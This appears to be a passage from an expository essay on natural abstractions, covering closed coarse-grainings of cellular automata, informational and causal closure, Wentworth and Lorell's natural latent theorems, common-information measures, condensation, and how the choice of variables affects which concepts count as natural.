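Gases are a favourable example because physicists already knew which quantities to check. Finding out how common closed summaries are would require testing every possible grouping in a large family of systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld came close to this with elementary cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256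 rules. Some produce simple stripes and others produce patterns that look random. At least one, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for ways to replace each block with a single coarse cell. A replacement succeeds if running the original rule for N steps and then summarising the blocks gives the same result as summarising the blocks first and then running some coarser rule for one step. This is the test for a closed coarse-graining, applied to a system without randomness, and they required it to hold exactly for every starting row.

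Israeli and Goldenfeld found working summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They suspected that more computing power would turn up summaries for these too, but they didn't know. They had tried every way of sorting blocks of up to four cells into black and white, which for four-cell blocks means 65,534 summaries.

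The summaries that work are not always the obvious ones. Under rule 105, a cell turns black if an even number of the three cells it depends on are black. Each pair of cells can be summarised by whether its two cells match, and the resulting coarse cells exactly follow another elementary rule, number 150. Counting the black cells in each pair is a more obvious summary, but the counts can't predict later counts. For example, take three neighbouring pairs that contain one, one and no black cells. If they are white-black, white-black, white-white, then two steps later both cells of the middle pair are white. If they are white-black, black-white, white-white, both are black. The middle pair's cells match in both cases, consistent with rule 150.

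In the example of things with 100 yes-or-no features, the features themselves were informative, and recording whether two of them differed was useless. Under rule 105, however, whether two cells differ is the part that follows a law of its own. A system's dynamics can therefore make a combination that looks contrived worth recording and rule out one that looks natural.

A summary can also be closed even if the information it leaves out doesn't fade. Rule 146 produces an apparently random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and made a coarse cell black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink at a constant rate. Yet changing a single cell inside a mixed block can alter the fine pattern over a region that keeps growing. The discarded details still affect one another, but the summary is closed because those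 effects never reach it.

Some of the successes are not very impressive. In rule 110, the pattern white-black-white-black-white can appear only in the starting row. Sorting blocks of five cells into "this pattern" and "anything else" is therefore closed, but only because every block after the start is in the second group. Summaries that keep more of rule 110's behaviour compress it very little. With blocks of six cells, they could merge just one pair of the 64 possible blocks, and with blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate about 28% of the possibilities.

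Closed summaries are far more common than chance would suggest. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* reports that about a third of the elementary rules have a closed two-colour summary with blocks of only two cells. A two-cell block amounts to one four-coloured cell, but only about one in 16 million randomly chosen rules for four-coloured cells passed the same test.

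Their explanation is that the rule for large blocks contains very little information. The full table for blocks of four cells takes 16,384 bits, but the eight bits of the original rule generate all of it. Such a repetitive table has many regularities that a summary can use. In numerical experiments with artificial rules, the more compressible the table was, the more often a valid summary existed. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjectured, with numerical support but no proof, that almost every cellular automaton has a closed summary at a large enough scale. If something similar holds for physics, a world with simple local laws would tend to have usable high-level descriptions.

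They also concluded that a system and its observer both determine the coarse description. The system's rule determines which summaries are valid, and many rules allow several, from which the observer picks one. In rule 184, a simple model of traffic, black cells are cars that move right whenever the next cell is free. An observer can group the cells in pairs and track only whether each pair is empty, half full or full, or can use longer blocks and keep more detail. A block of four cells has five possible counts of cars, but the summary they found needs six states, because the count alone isn't quite enough to predict the next count.

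### Prediction, control and noise

Most real systems are too noisy for exact rules of this kind. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, study closure in random processes, and compare a closed level of description to software, whose results don't depend on the individual electrons in the chip. They distinguish three ways in which a summary of a system can be self-contained:

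- *Informational closure*: the summary's past predicts its future as well as the full low-level past does.
- *Causal closure*: every difference in the low-level past that affects the summary's future is visible in the summary's own past.
- *Computational closure*: the simplest model that predicts the summary is itself a coarse-graining of the simplest model that predicts the full system.

Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent. For a summary of the present state, either one implies computational closure, but computational closure doesn't imply either of them. The equivalence links prediction to control. For example, if the temperature of a glass of water is a closed summary, warming the glass is enough to control its later temperature, even though nobody can set the momentum of a chosen molecule. This guarantee of control holds only if the low-level description includes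 everything relevant. Otherwise, a closed summary is only the best available guess about what causes what.

Closure alone is a weak requirement because, as Rosas and colleagues point out, pure noise satisfies it. If part of a system is a new coin toss at every step, the present toss predicts the next one as well as complete knowledge of the system does, since neither helps. To exclude such cases, they compare the models that the summaries require. They group a process's possible histories by the predictions they lead to, and the number of groups shows how much the model has to track. A series of coin tosses has only one group, so its model is no richer than one that tracks nothing. The cat's side of the house would also have only one group if the cat were as likely to change rooms on its floor as to stay put, with a probability of 0.45 for each. If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, the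 side would still count as a separate level, although it would give only 0.007 bits. Their method removes only summaries with no predictive value and doesn't grade the rest.

Their framework also shows how much the dynamics narrow the options. The four rooms can be grouped in 15 ways, including keeping them all separate and putting them all together. Seven of these groupings are closed: the two extremes, grouping by floor, by side or by opposite corners, and the two that merge the rooms on one floor but keep those on the other apart. Ten states have 115,975 possible groupings. Rosas and colleagues show that the closed ones always form a hierarchy ordered from fine to coarse, which in most systems is much smaller than the full set. *Emergence* (2025), a review, repeats these results but questions how the three kinds of closure relate to novelty, which is what many scientists mean by emergence,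 since a level can be self-contained without being new or interesting.

### Lost or only dispersed

The classical laws of motion are reversible at the level of individual particles, which conflicts with the claim in the structural case that collisions destroy information. If every molecule in a box reversed its velocity, the gas would return to its starting state. Two different starting states therefore never lead to the same later state, and the full state of the gas an hour from now still contains all the information about the gas today.

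Reversible laws can still make information disappear from view. Suppose a pointer moves along an endless row of 0s and 1s, each set by a fair coin toss, going one place to the right at every step. An observer can read only the three digits to the right of the pointer. After one step, two of the original three digits are still in view. After three steps none are, and the observer's new reading has no mutual information with the original one. But the row hasn't changed, and moving the pointer back three places recovers everything. Chaos works in much the same way on the digits of a molecule's position. Digits too fine for anyone to have measured move up until they affect where the molecule goes, and the information the observer once had ends up in correlations between molecules that are too fine for any instrument to read.

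This limits what the Telephone Theorem can establish. If each stage is the complete state of a reversible system, the theorem still holds, but the quantity that survives is the entire starting state, including both the energy and the odd-or-even count. Energy outlasts the count only when noise comes in from outside or the observer's view is limited, so "lost" here means lost to a limited observer.

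The loss is therefore relative to an observer, but it hardly matters which one. Because errors double with each collision, better instruments help very little. Measuring a million times more precisely lets an observer track about 20 more collisions, which for a molecule of air take a few billionths of a second. A physics laboratory can measure far more than an insect can, yet both lose track of the molecules at practically the same time, and adopting different goals wouldn't change that. Only an observer with virtually unlimited precision would escape the loss, and whether one could exist depends partly on physical limits on computing. Observers within those limits can't get the information they need to track the odd-or-even count, so tracking it is impossible for them rather than merely inconvenient.

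### Infinite distance and the size of summaries

Another objection is that the theorem describes what remains in the limit of infinitely many steps but puts no bound on how much remains.

If a chain of computers copies a one-gigabyte file from one to the next without error, all 8 billion bits survive. The theorem holds for this chain too, and it would hold even if no information in the world were ever lost. The claim that most systems have small summaries therefore needs separate support. Wentworth had written that his theorem "basically" proved this claim, while noting that he hadn't yet dealt with the size of the summary. *Natural Abstractions* disagrees, because the claim was about size.

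The infinite limit also discards too much. *Natural Abstractions* observes that a turning gear's speed is visible from a few feet away but lost in the noise from another galaxy. The cat's house has the same problem when the door to the stairs is open. The correlation for the floor is multiplied by 0.8 every minute, so after 52 minutes it is as weak as the correlation for the side was after five. In the infinite limit, the floor and the side both carry zero bits about the start, so the theorem doesn't distinguish them. The floor is the better abstraction because its correlation fades more slowly, a difference that appears only at finite times.

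Wentworth agreed with both complaints when he replied to *Natural Abstractions*. He said his experience of physics had led him to assume there must be few conserved quantities. He now thought he hadn't shown this in a way others could check, and that it was arguably false in general. He also said the finite case was harder than he had expected.

The concession makes the size of summaries a question for observation, and the slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* treat it as one. They argue that science could hardly work as it does if small summaries weren't common. They also give a numerical example listing the strengths of the separate linear correlations in a system. The strongest is nearly 5,000 times the second, which is over 600 times the third, so one or two numbers would capture almost everything that can be predicted linearly. This is a clear case of a small summary,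 but one example can't show how typical such cases are.

Over finite times, much depends on whether some quantities fade far more slowly than the rest, as the floor does in the cat's house. The cat's current floor predicts its floor ten minutes later slightly better than its current side predicts its side one minute later. During those minutes, an observer who wants to predict the cat has one obvious thing to track. Suppose instead that the cat stays put with probability 0.5, moves along its floor with probability 0.2, and moves to each room on the other floor with probability 0.15. The floor, the side and the opposite corners all remain closed, but their correlations are now multiplied by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 each minute. The floor still fades most slowly, but only by a little, so two observers with slightly different needs could reasonably track different things. *Natural Abstractions* leaves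 open which of these situations is typical of the world, and whether there are clearly separate levels of abstraction or one level shades smoothly into the next.

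## When two observers must share a variable

Two observers can make exactly the same predictions and still describe the world differently. Quine made this a well-known problem for science, since no observation can decide between theories that agree about every observation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one observer can nevertheless be certain that another observer's model contains a particular variable, whatever else that model contains.

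In their setting, two agents, Alice and Bob, predict two observables, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of values. Each agent explains its observations with a latent variable, which is a quantity it doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent may differ from Bob's.

For example, suppose the door to the stairs in the cat's house is shut, and Alice and Bob both see which room the cat is in at noon and again at one o'clock. Alice's latent is the cat's floor, and Bob's is its exact room at noon. Both expect the cat to stay on its floor and give even odds on the two rooms there at one o'clock. Their predictions match, although Alice's latent holds 1 bit and Bob's holds 2.

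### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The mediation error is the information that the observables still give about each other once Λ is known, I(X₁;X₂ | Λ). When Λ is the cat's floor, this error is negligible for sightings an hour apart. If the sightings were one minute apart, the error would be 0.029 bits, because the cat would be slightly more likely to be in the same room than in the one next to it.

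A latent is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we see just one observable. The floor has no redundancy error, since either sighting reveals it. Bob's latent has an error of 1 bit, because we can't tell from the cat's room at one o'clock which of the two rooms on that floor it was in at noon.

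Either condition is easy to meet alone. The statement "the cat is in the house" is perfectly redundant but explains none of the connections between the sightings, while a complete list of what the cat did would explain all of them. A natural latent meets both conditions. In Wentworth and Lorell's standard example, the observables are the low-level states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, and the natural latent is the temperature. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the chunks are almost independent given the temperature.

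### The two theorems

Theorem 1 states that any latent that mediates between the observables determines any latent that is redundant across them. If Λ is the mediator and Λ′ is the redundant latent, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ′. Both observables reveal Λ′, so the information about Λ′ is something they share. Everything they share has to pass through Λ, so Λ must reveal Λ′ too.

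For two observables, the proof takes two steps. Someone who knows Λ and wants to know Λ′ can look at X₁, which leaves at most H(Λ′ | X₁) of uncertainty. Therefore

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁).

The middle term is what X₁ reveals about Λ′ beyond what Λ does. It can't be large, because X₂ also reveals almost all of Λ′, and X₁ says almost nothing about X₂ once we know Λ:

I(Λ′;X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

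Putting the second inequality into the first gives the theorem.

Alice knows only that Bob agrees with her about the observables and that his latent, whichever it is, mediates between those observables. Her own latent does too. By Theorem 2, she can be sure that her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half follows from Theorem 1. The "only if" half holds because Bob can always use the whole of X₁ as his latent. X₁ always mediates, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once we know X₁. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so X₁ must determine her latent. Bob could equally well choose X₂, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

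The theorem does not rule out unnatural abstractions, because it allows a correct model to contain any amount of material that nobody else would want. Bob's latent in the cat's house contains the floor and one surplus bit, the side of the house the cat was on at noon, and his model is still correct. In the gas, he could track the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk instead of the temperature, and his predictions would still be exactly right.

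Bob can't leave the floor out and still meet the conditions. If he tracks only the side of the house, the sighting at noon still gives 1 bit about the sighting at one o'clock because it reveals the floor, so his latent has a mediation error of 1 bit. Different goals or a bigger computer wouldn't reduce that error. If a natural latent exists, a model that meets the conditions can include an unnatural abstraction alongside it, but not in place of it.

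That is a real but narrow impossibility. A variable can be a function of Bob's latent and still be hard to work out from it, since Bob might store the noon state after a one-way scrambling. The theorem also requires his latent to mediate, so it wouldn't apply if he memorised the probability of each pair of rooms and used no latent. Wentworth and Lorell justify the requirement by saying that people who build such models typically aim for it.

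It also follows that a natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so a natural latent is unique up to recoding. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited bandwidth to favour the smallest mediator, and minds that must cope with an unreliable input to favour the largest redundant latent. They offer these as intuitions, without proof.

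They also suggest a use in science. A physicist who works with natural latents can be sure that a later theory will contain them, whatever else it contains, as long as the old theory predicted the two observables correctly and the new one explains everything that connects them.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through Theorem 1 with a coin of unknown bias. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables.

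The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant. The first batch determines it, and the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. A rough calculation gives about the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens with probability 0.06 and leaves roughly 1 bit of uncertainty.

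The mediation error is 0 and the redundancy error is 0.058, so by the theorem someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the median by at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

But the median is not a natural latent. The two batches give nearly 4 bits of information about each other, because the number of heads in one is a good guide to the number in the other. The median is a yes-or-no fact, so it can account for at most 1 of those bits. Carol has a perfect mediator and an almost perfectly redundant latent, but they are different variables.

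### When no natural latent exists

For an exact natural latent to exist, some function of X₁ must always equal some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given that shared value. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are each strings of two random bits, with the same first bit and independent second bits, the shared first bit is the natural latent.

Most pairs are less simple. If we open the door to the stairs in the cat's house, the cat's floor now and its floor a minute later are two fair bits that disagree 10% of the time. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) works out three measures of what such a pair has in common, two of which date from the 1970s.

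Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much both sides can extract with certainty. *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a documentation page for the software package dit, presents this as a game. Each player sees one of the variables and writes down a symbol. The players can't communicate, their symbols must match every time, and they want the symbols to be as varied as possible. In the cat's house, all four combinations of floors occur. A player who writes one symbol for "upstairs" and another for "downstairs" will eventually fail to match the other player. Both must therefore write the same symbol whichever floor they see, so the largest exactly redundant variable carries 0 bits.

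The mutual information between the two floors is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

Aaron Wyner asked how much it takes to explain the connection completely. The smallest mediator here is a hidden fair bit. Each observed floor matches the hidden bit except with probability a = 0.0528, independently of the other floor. The two floors then disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) = 0.1, as they should. The hidden bit carries

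1 + h(0.1) − 2h(a) = 0.873 bits

about the pair. This is more than the floors reveal about each other, because a complete explanation has to include some details of each floor that the other one doesn't show. Wyner's quantity also limits how short a common description can be if two separate devices must each generate their own variable from it. *Learning with Succinct Common Representation Based on Wyner’s Common Information* (2019) bases a generative model for paired data on this limit.

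The information that both sides can extract is always part of what each reveals about the other, which is never more than a mediator has to carry. An exact natural latent is both extractable and a mediator, so when one exists, the extractable information is at least as large as the smallest mediator, and all three measures must be equal.

| Pair of observables | Extractable by both (Gács–Körner) | Mutual information | Smallest mediator (Wyner) |
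|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit strings with the same first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair bits that disagree 0.5% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Fair bits that disagree 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Gaussian variables with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 |

(All figures are in bits.)

The second row is a copied bit that noise replaces with a fresh coin toss 1% of the time. The noise hardly affects the mutual information, but it removes everything the two sides could extract with certainty. Exact natural latents are therefore extremely rare, so the theory has to rely on approximate ones. In the second row, the mutual information and the smallest mediator differ by only 0.04 bits, so the hidden bit is very nearly natural. In the third row they differ by 0.34 bits, so the claim that both observers must have the same concept is much weaker.

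### How small the errors can be

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) turns these gaps into limits on how natural any latent can be. It measures redundancy error as the information that one observable still gives about the latent after we have seen the other. For any latent and any pair of observables,

I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ;X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂ | Λ).

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. On the right, the first two terms give how much the latent's information about the observables exceeds the information they share, and the last term is the mediation error. For two floors that disagree 10% of the time, the hidden bit's redundancy errors total 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits each, and no exact mediator can have a smaller total.

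The trade-off between the two kinds of error has a simple formula if the observables are Gaussian, meaning they follow bell curves and have only linear relationships. With a correlation of 0.8, a latent that mediates exactly has redundancy errors of at least 0.424 bits on average. Leaving 0.05 of the 0.737 shared bits unexplained can reduce each redundancy error to 0.258 bits. The largest of the three errors, one for mediation and two for redundancy, can be made no smaller than 0.159 bits.

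As the correlation between two Gaussian observables approaches 1, the redundancy error of the best exact mediator rises towards half a bit. It drops to zero only if the observables are identical. Carol's coin is similar. The bias explains everything her two batches have in common, but a second batch always doubles her evidence. This halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information however many flips she started with. Wentworth and Lorell had used a die's bias as an example of an approximate natural latent.

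*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. That is right for noisy views, but the difference can be small relative to what they share. The half-bit error stays fixed while the shared information grows without limit. At a correlation of 0.999, the observables already share about 4.5 bits, so each observer is missing a small part of a large concept. With yes-or-no variables, even the absolute error shrinks to zero as the noise does. The post suggests that this may be part of why language and the genetic code use discrete symbols.

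The equation for the sum of the errors holds for every distribution, but the trade-off formula covers only Gaussian ones. The *Introduction* to the same series of posts acknowledges that the universe is "not even approximately jointly Gaussian", so these figures illustrate how such limits behave but don't measure the errors in real concepts.

### Latents that contain noise

The equation for the errors uses a weaker test of redundancy than Wentworth and Lorell's theorems do. Suppose Alice's latent consists of the cat's floor and the result of a private coin toss. Neither sighting of the cat reveals the toss, so her latent fails the stricter test by 1 bit, but it passes the weaker one because the second sighting adds nothing to what the first revealed about the latent. A latent that passes the weaker test can therefore contain any amount of irrelevant noise.

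Researchers want to know whether a clean natural latent exists whenever a noisy one does. In a background note to *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell say they adopted the strict test because they believed they had proved this, but they had to withdraw the proof. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen describe finding a fatal flaw after about 20 hours working through the proof. Theorems 1 and 2 still hold because they don't depend on it, but it was no longer clear how many systems they covered. Harwood and Gillen still thought the claim was true. In their numerical searches over small examples, the best clean latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best noisy one.

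Lorell (2026) settled the question in August with *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, which reports a proof written with the help of language models and verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof covers any two observables with finitely many values. If some latent passes the weak tests with a given total error, then some function of the observables passes the strict ones with a total error at most 1,771 times as large.

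Contributors to the discussion soon reported reducing the constant to 698 and then to 96, and another reported that it can't be lower than 1.948. The difference matters in practice because, to guarantee a clean latent with a total error below 1 bit, a noisy latent needs a total error of about 0.01 bits if the constant is 96, while half a bit would be enough if it were 2.

### Small disagreements about the observables

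Both theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables, which real observers never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that a seemingly small disagreement can leave the agents with completely different natural latents.

Their example is a channel that takes in a random million-bit message and outputs another million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the distance between their predictions, is only about 50 bits in either direction. This is how much evidence it would take to persuade one of them of the other's view.

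Alice's natural latent is the entire message. Its redundancy error is only about a billionth of a bit, because she thinks the output will almost certainly reveal the input. Bob's natural latent is empty because he sees nothing for it to explain, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are almost perfectly natural by their owners' standards, but Alice's contains a million more bits than Bob's.

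The example rules out any theorem under which observers with a small divergence must have similar natural latents. It is less clear whether it undermines the idea of shared concepts, because Alice and Bob hold opposite theories about the channel and could learn which is right by comparing one input with its output. Readers of the post objected that a brief but decisive experiment ought to change people's concepts. One added that a realistic agent might keep both theories, each with its own latent, instead of looking for one latent to cover the mixture. These replies suggest that the divergence is a poor measure of how alike two world models are, but they don't offer a better one.

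Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. Each agent can replace the message with a latent made by resampling, which means drawing a new value for each observable from its probabilities given the other. Alice's latent then usually contains the message, and Bob's usually contains random noise. The agents still disagree about how often each case occurs, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what any particular value of the latent implies about the channel. A month later, Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound for latents of this kind, but called the bound "mediocre" because it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

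*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) starts from a mixture of models instead. Suppose an investment firm predicts share prices by taking a weighted average of several models, and "market conditions", estimated from half of the companies in a share index, form an approximate natural latent for that average. If they continue to do so when the firm changes the weights, then by the theorem they are approximately natural for each of the models. If one of the models produced random prices, the latent would fail once that model had enough weight. Alice's latent fails in the same way if we give Bob's theory more weight.

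### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) gives another argument that observers must share concepts. Abram Demski explains the theory in *Condensation* and contrasts it with Shannon's information theory, which deals with how to encode information when all of it must be encoded. Eisenstat considers how to organise information for someone who will need only some of it. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski compares the result to a library whose card catalogue shows readers which books to fetch for a given question.

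A librarian can store the pair of two-bit strings with the same first bit in three books, one for the shared bit, which is the natural latent, and one for each string's private bit. A reader then fetches 2 bits for either string or 3 bits for both, and Shannon's bound shows that no other arrangement could need fewer.

Bob's preferred latent, the whole of the first string, would also work as a book. But a reader who wanted only the second string would have to fetch all of the first string to get the shared bit, plus the second string's private bit, for a total of 3 bits instead of 2. Bob's library still gives correct answers, but condensation penalizes the surplus that Theorem 2 allows.

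Perfect organisation is as rare as an exact natural latent. For two fair bits that disagree 10% of the time, a perfect library would need 1 bit to answer for either one and 1.469 bits to answer for both. To avoid waste, a shared book could contain only what can be determined with certainty from either bit alone, which is nothing. The library would therefore need two separate books totalling 2 bits, rather than 1.469. *Research directions in condensation* accordingly lists "almost perfect condensation" among the main subjects of current work.

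Condensation is also meant to cover a collection of concepts, each relevant to different questions, whereas a natural latent is a single variable that every observable reveals. Gillen and Chiang (2026) say in *A summary of condensation* that this would be valuable because there often seem to be many ways to divide a model of the world into concepts, and the choice appears to depend on the modeller's starting assumptions and on details of how the model works.

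Eisenstat's main result on this point is his objectivity theorem. Demski says it is meant to show that if two agents agree about some objective observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, then under further assumptions they will also share many abstract concepts. Eisenstat calls these observables the "given variables". Wentworth and Lorell's agents, Alice and Bob, must also agree at the start, because they have to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way before either theorem applies.

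## How far naturalness depends on the choice of variables

If Alice and Bob both divided their gas in some other way, the theorems might pick out a shared variable other than temperature, or none. *Natural Abstractions* counts this dependence on the choice of variables among the main gaps in the theory. Every proposed definition of a natural abstraction starts from a list of variables that the theory doesn't supply. An abstraction that looks unnatural with one list might look natural with another that describes the world equally well.

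### Two particles on a line

Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are either both on the positive side of zero or both on the negative side. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the pair settles around +10 or −10 nanometres, and each particle then jitters independently around that point by about 1 nanometre, following a bell curve. Either particle's position reveals which side the pair is on, and once we know the side, the positions are independent. The positions x₁ and x₂ therefore share 1 bit of information, and the side is an almost perfect natural latent.

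We could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and its separation. If the masses are equal, these are

m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and s = x₁ − x₂.

This description loses no information, because x₁ = m + s/2 and x₂ = m − s/2. But the separation s depends only on the jitters, and for bell curves of equal width the difference between two jitters is independent of their average. So m and s share 0 bits. The side can still be inferred from the centre of mass m but not from s, so it is no longer redundant, and the only natural latent over m and s is an empty one.

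A change of variables can also create shared information. If two independent quantities follow bell curves, one spread three times as widely as the other, their sum and difference have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8 and share 0.737 bits. Copying a variable also creates shared information, since the copy contains everything in the original.

Physicists use both descriptions of the particles, for different purposes. Positions suit an observer who can look in only one place at a time, because a detector beside the first particle can measure x₁, but no detector at a single place can measure the separation. The centre of mass and the separation are better for predicting motion. If two atoms attract each other and nothing else acts on them, the centre of mass moves at a constant speed, and how the separation changes depends only on its current value and rate of change. Each of these gives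 a closed coarse-graining, but the position and speed of one atom do not, because the force on it depends on where the other atom is.

Closure and ease of local measurement therefore favour different sets of variables here. *Natural Abstractions* says that many practical settings may have one intuitively right choice of variables, but it describes this as extremely speculative and identifies no good theory for finding that choice.

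### Mixtures of speed and temperature

The turning gear raises a different difficulty, because it arises even when everyone agrees on the parts. Any patch of the gear reveals both its speed of rotation ω and its temperature T, and therefore any mixture aω + bT. In suitable units, let

u = ω + T and v = ω − T.

One mind might track ω and T while another tracks u and v. Each can calculate the other's numbers by adding, subtracting and halving. If ω and T together form a natural latent for two patches of the gear, then so do u and v, with the same errors, because entropy and mutual information don't change when we relabel a variable reversibly. Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness result treats the two pairs as one latent, so it determines which information both minds must hold, but not how either mind divides that information into concepts. *Natural Abstractions* makes the same criticism of the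 mathematics as a whole, which defines all the redundant information at once without defining separate abstractions within it.

Wentworth wrote in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural* that even weak or narrow minds should draw on a discrete set of abstractions. His claim requires those abstractions to be separate, but no theorem rules out the mixtures.

One might require the concepts in a set to be independent. Suppose the gear is either slow or fast and either cold or hot, with all four combinations equally likely. Speed and temperature then share no information. If we write slow and cold as 0 and fast and hot as 1, their sum and difference share 1 bit, since a sum of 2, for example, means the difference is 0. This requirement therefore excludes u and v in this case.

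It doesn't exclude every odd pair. We could keep the speed and replace the temperature with "match", which is true if the gear is slow and cold or fast and hot. Speed and match are also two independent fair bits, and together they determine the temperature. If ω and T follow independent bell curves, independence doesn't even exclude simple mixtures. Once we scale ω and T to have the same spread, the quantities

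ω cos θ + T sin θ and −ω sin θ + T cos θ

are independent for every angle θ.

The gear's interactions with other things give a better reason to keep ω and T apart. A blowtorch raises the temperature without changing the speed, but it changes both u and v. The speed of a second gear meshed with the first depends on ω, and how badly the first gear burns a hand depends on T. Someone who tracks ω and T can answer a question about either effect from one number, while someone who tracks u and v needs both. Under condensation, that would count as a saving, as long as people ask the two questions separately.

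But a brake slows the gear and heats it at the same time. If the gear and brake are in an insulated box and share a temperature, and if their combined heat capacity C is constant, braking changes ω and T but preserves

½Iω² + CT,

where I measures how hard the gear is to spin. This is the energy of rotation plus the thermal energy, up to a constant. It mixes speed with temperature, and yet it's one of the most useful quantities in physics. Whether a mixture is natural therefore depends on which processes the gear takes part in, and a list of what each patch reveals doesn't include those processes.

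### Grue as a change of labels

"Match" combines temperature with speed in the same way that "grue" combines colour with a date. Let C record whether a stone is green or blue, let D record whether anyone examines it before 2030, and let G record whether it is grue or bleen. Once we know D, we can work out G from C and C from G. So for any other variable Y,

I(G;Y | D) = I(C;Y | D).

If our records include D, we can replace every colour with "grue" or "bleen" without changing any measurement of information.

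Without D, which records whether a stone was examined before 2030, "green" and "grue" can carry different amounts of information. Suppose half the stones in a collection are emeralds, all green, and half are sapphires, all blue. Colour gives 1 bit about the kind of stone. If people examine a random 90% of each kind before 2030, knowing only whether a stone is grue gives 0.53 bits, and if they examine half, it gives none. Adding D restores the full bit in both cases. "Grue" is therefore less informative than colour only for an observer who doesn't know when people examined the stones. Among stones that people have already examined by 2029, the two are equally informative, because the grue stones are exactly the green ones.

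Natural latents survive the same relabelling. Suppose geologists on another planet don't yet know whether its emeralds are green or blue, but are sure they are all the same colour. The colours of an emerald they examine in 2029 and one nobody examines until 2031 then share 1 bit of information. In the grue/bleen vocabulary, the second emerald is bleen if the first is grue, and grue if the first is bleen. They still share 1 bit, since two records can have mutual information without using the same word.

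This result depends on the geologists' assumption about a single colour. Someone who expected all the emeralds to be grue would assign different probabilities to the second stone. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems apply only to observers who already assign the same probabilities, so the theorems can't settle Goodman's dispute, which is about what to expect.

Instruments offer some evidence of a real difference between green and grue. A light sensor behind a green filter works in the same way in 2029 and 2031. A grue detector would need a clock and, from 2030 onwards, a record of which stones people had examined before then. This difference is a fact about filters, but only if filters don't start to behave differently in 2030. A speaker of the grue language could also redescribe the filters, and then the eyes that look at the sensor. To stop this, we would need physical grounds for preferring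 some variables to others.

### What an observer can sense

An observer's senses usually limit which variables it can choose from. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood imagines two systems with the same goals and the same freedom to explore. One sees through a colour camera and the other through an otherwise identical black-and-white camera. If only the first forms the concept "blue", he says, we would blame the camera and not conclude that blue is unnatural. He suspects that, for any abstraction, one could build an observer that fails to form it just by changing what the observer can detect.

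If a red card and a blue card look equally bright to the black-and-white camera, its pictures contain no information about which is which, so no amount of computation can determine it. But a system that can act on the world can put a red filter in front of the lens. The red card will then look bright and the blue card dark, so the same camera's pictures will show which is which.

Wentworth replies to Harwood that people can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew. He expects minds with very different senses to need more capability before they converge. Another commenter mentioned Tadoma, a method deafblind people use to follow speech by touching the speaker's face. Both examples are good evidence that a missing sense needn't put a concept permanently out of reach. They are weaker evidence that different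 minds converge, because the people who learned about radio were humans, who had long shared most of their concepts.

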